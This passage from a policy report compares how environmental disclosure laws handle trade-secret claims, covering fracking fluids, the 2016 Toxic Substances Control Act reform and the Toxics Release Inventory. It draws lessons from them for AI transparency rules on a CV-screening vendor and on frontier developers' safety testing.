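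Public opinion may also restrain secrecy claims. *Environmental Transparency and Value Appropriation from Innovation* found, in data on more than 170,000 wells, that drillers claimed fewer secrets in congressional districts with more support for environmental regulation. The link was stronger for companies whose geological resources suited their recipes. Rivals without such resources would gain less from copying the recipes, so those companies risked less by disclosing them.

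States have tried to make drillers justify their trade secret claims. In 2014 Wyoming's Supreme Court held that drillers and regulators must show why they are withholding fracking ingredients, as SEJ's *Wyoming Supreme Court Doubts 'Trade Secret' Loophole on Fracking Disclosure* (2014) reports. The Daily Climate's *Fix trade secret law to protect precious water from fracking* describes a 2017 Montana law that requires drillers to substantiate each claim.

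A change of format might also help. When companies listed all their chemicals together, without showing which product each belonged to, they withheld over 75% less. Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi explain that this format, which became widely encouraged in 2016, makes it harder for a competitor to work out the recipe. The companies that chose it early may have been less secretive to begin with, so it may not work as well for others. The CV vendor could similarly publish the combined make-up of its training data for all 40 employers.

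### Making companies justify chemical secrets

Federal law on industrial chemicals now has one of the most thorough procedures for checking secrecy claims, though it used to have one of the weakest. *Toward a New U.S. Chemicals Policy* notes that in 2005 the EPA reported confidentiality claims in 95% of companies' notices about new chemicals. In one assessment, 90% of the claims hid the chemical's identity.

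In 2016 Congress reformed the Toxic Substances Control Act. A company that wants to keep information confidential now has to follow these rules:

- It makes the claim when it submits the information and certifies that it has protected the secret, that publication would probably cause it substantial competitive harm, and that rivals could not easily discover the secret by reverse engineering.
- It gives reasons for most kinds of claim. It doesn't have to for a few categories that Congress presumed to be sensitive, such as details of the manufacturing process and the names of customers.
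- The EPA reviews every claim to hide the identity of a chemical already on the market, and at least a quarter of the other claims that need reasons, normally within 90 days.
- If the EPA rejects a claim, it explains why and gives the company 30 days' notice before publishing, so that the company can go to court.
- Most claims expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again.

A company that withholds a chemical's identity must provide a generic name that describes the chemical's structure. State officials, doctors and emergency workers can get confidential information if they need it, usually after agreeing to protect it.

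Health and safety studies get no protection from disclosure, except for parts that would reveal how a company makes a chemical or the proportions in a mixture. Congress thus decided in advance that companies can't keep evidence of harm secret. An AI law could do the same for error rates and safety test results, which would spare officials many of the disputes they would otherwise have to settle in Hattingh's review.

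The expiry rule would also suit AI, but ten years is far too long. A training method from 2016 would mainly be of historical interest today. A two-year limit might protect a developer's lead while letting researchers study the full file later.

The reform has produced some results. In 2021 the EPA listed 390 chemicals whose identities it expected to publish because companies had not kept up their secrecy claims. Those claims were probably not protecting much, since the companies let them lapse. The first claims under the new rules reached their ten-year limit only in June 2026, so it is too early to judge the limit's effect. There is little evidence on whether the reform made chemicals safer, and the reform covers only information submitted under that act. *An Environmental FOIA* argues that companies need little support to claim secrecy for information they give the EPA.

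Since the 1980s, the Toxics Release Inventory's rules have restricted trade secret claims. A company can withhold only a chemical's specific identity and must justify doing so when it files. Members of the public can petition to have the claim challenged, a right that Hattingh mentions in connection with hazardous chemicals. Companies have rarely made such claims, perhaps partly because they report what leaves the factory, which reveals less to a rival than a product's recipe would.

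### Figures, readers and secrets

Environmental disclosure seems to have worked partly because readers could compare the figures, someone could act on them, and claims of secrecy were checked. A justification statement only partly meets these conditions.

| Disclosure | Comparable figures | Who could act | Check on secrecy claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact statements | Few | Objectors, through the courts | Rarely an issue |
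| Toxics Release Inventory | Yes, but mostly companies' estimates | Investors and local groups | Reasons required; public can petition |
| Drinking-water reports | Yes, next to legal limits | Customers and voters | Not needed |
| Fracking forms | Partly | Local press and environmental groups | Weak in many states |
| CV vendor's statement | Error rates, if the law fixes the method | Employers, applicants with a legal claim, regulators | None unless the law adds one |

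The evidence is strongest for the second feature. Bonetti and colleagues found larger improvements where a newspaper or an environmental group was already active, and the water suppliers improved when their reports went directly to customers. Comparable figures probably matter too, but no study here tested a change of format alone. The evidence for checking secrecy claims is less direct. Jiang's results suggest that strict procedures discourage false claims, but water quality did not improve significantly more in states that made secrecy harder to claim.

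The argument in a justification statement is the part most like an impact statement. Two vendors could defend the same gap between age groups for different reasons, and an employer could not rank those reasons as it could rank error rates. Like a safety case, the argument is most useful to a reader who can reject it. Other readers would use it mainly to decide which figures to question.

Frontier AI developers are further from the conditions in which disclosure worked. There is no accepted test for catastrophic risk, so readers can't easily compare companies' results. Investors may care about a safety failure, but they may also welcome evidence that a model is unusually capable, even when that capability makes it dangerous. A law could require common tests run by independent evaluators, which would give published justifications some of what made the water reports effective.
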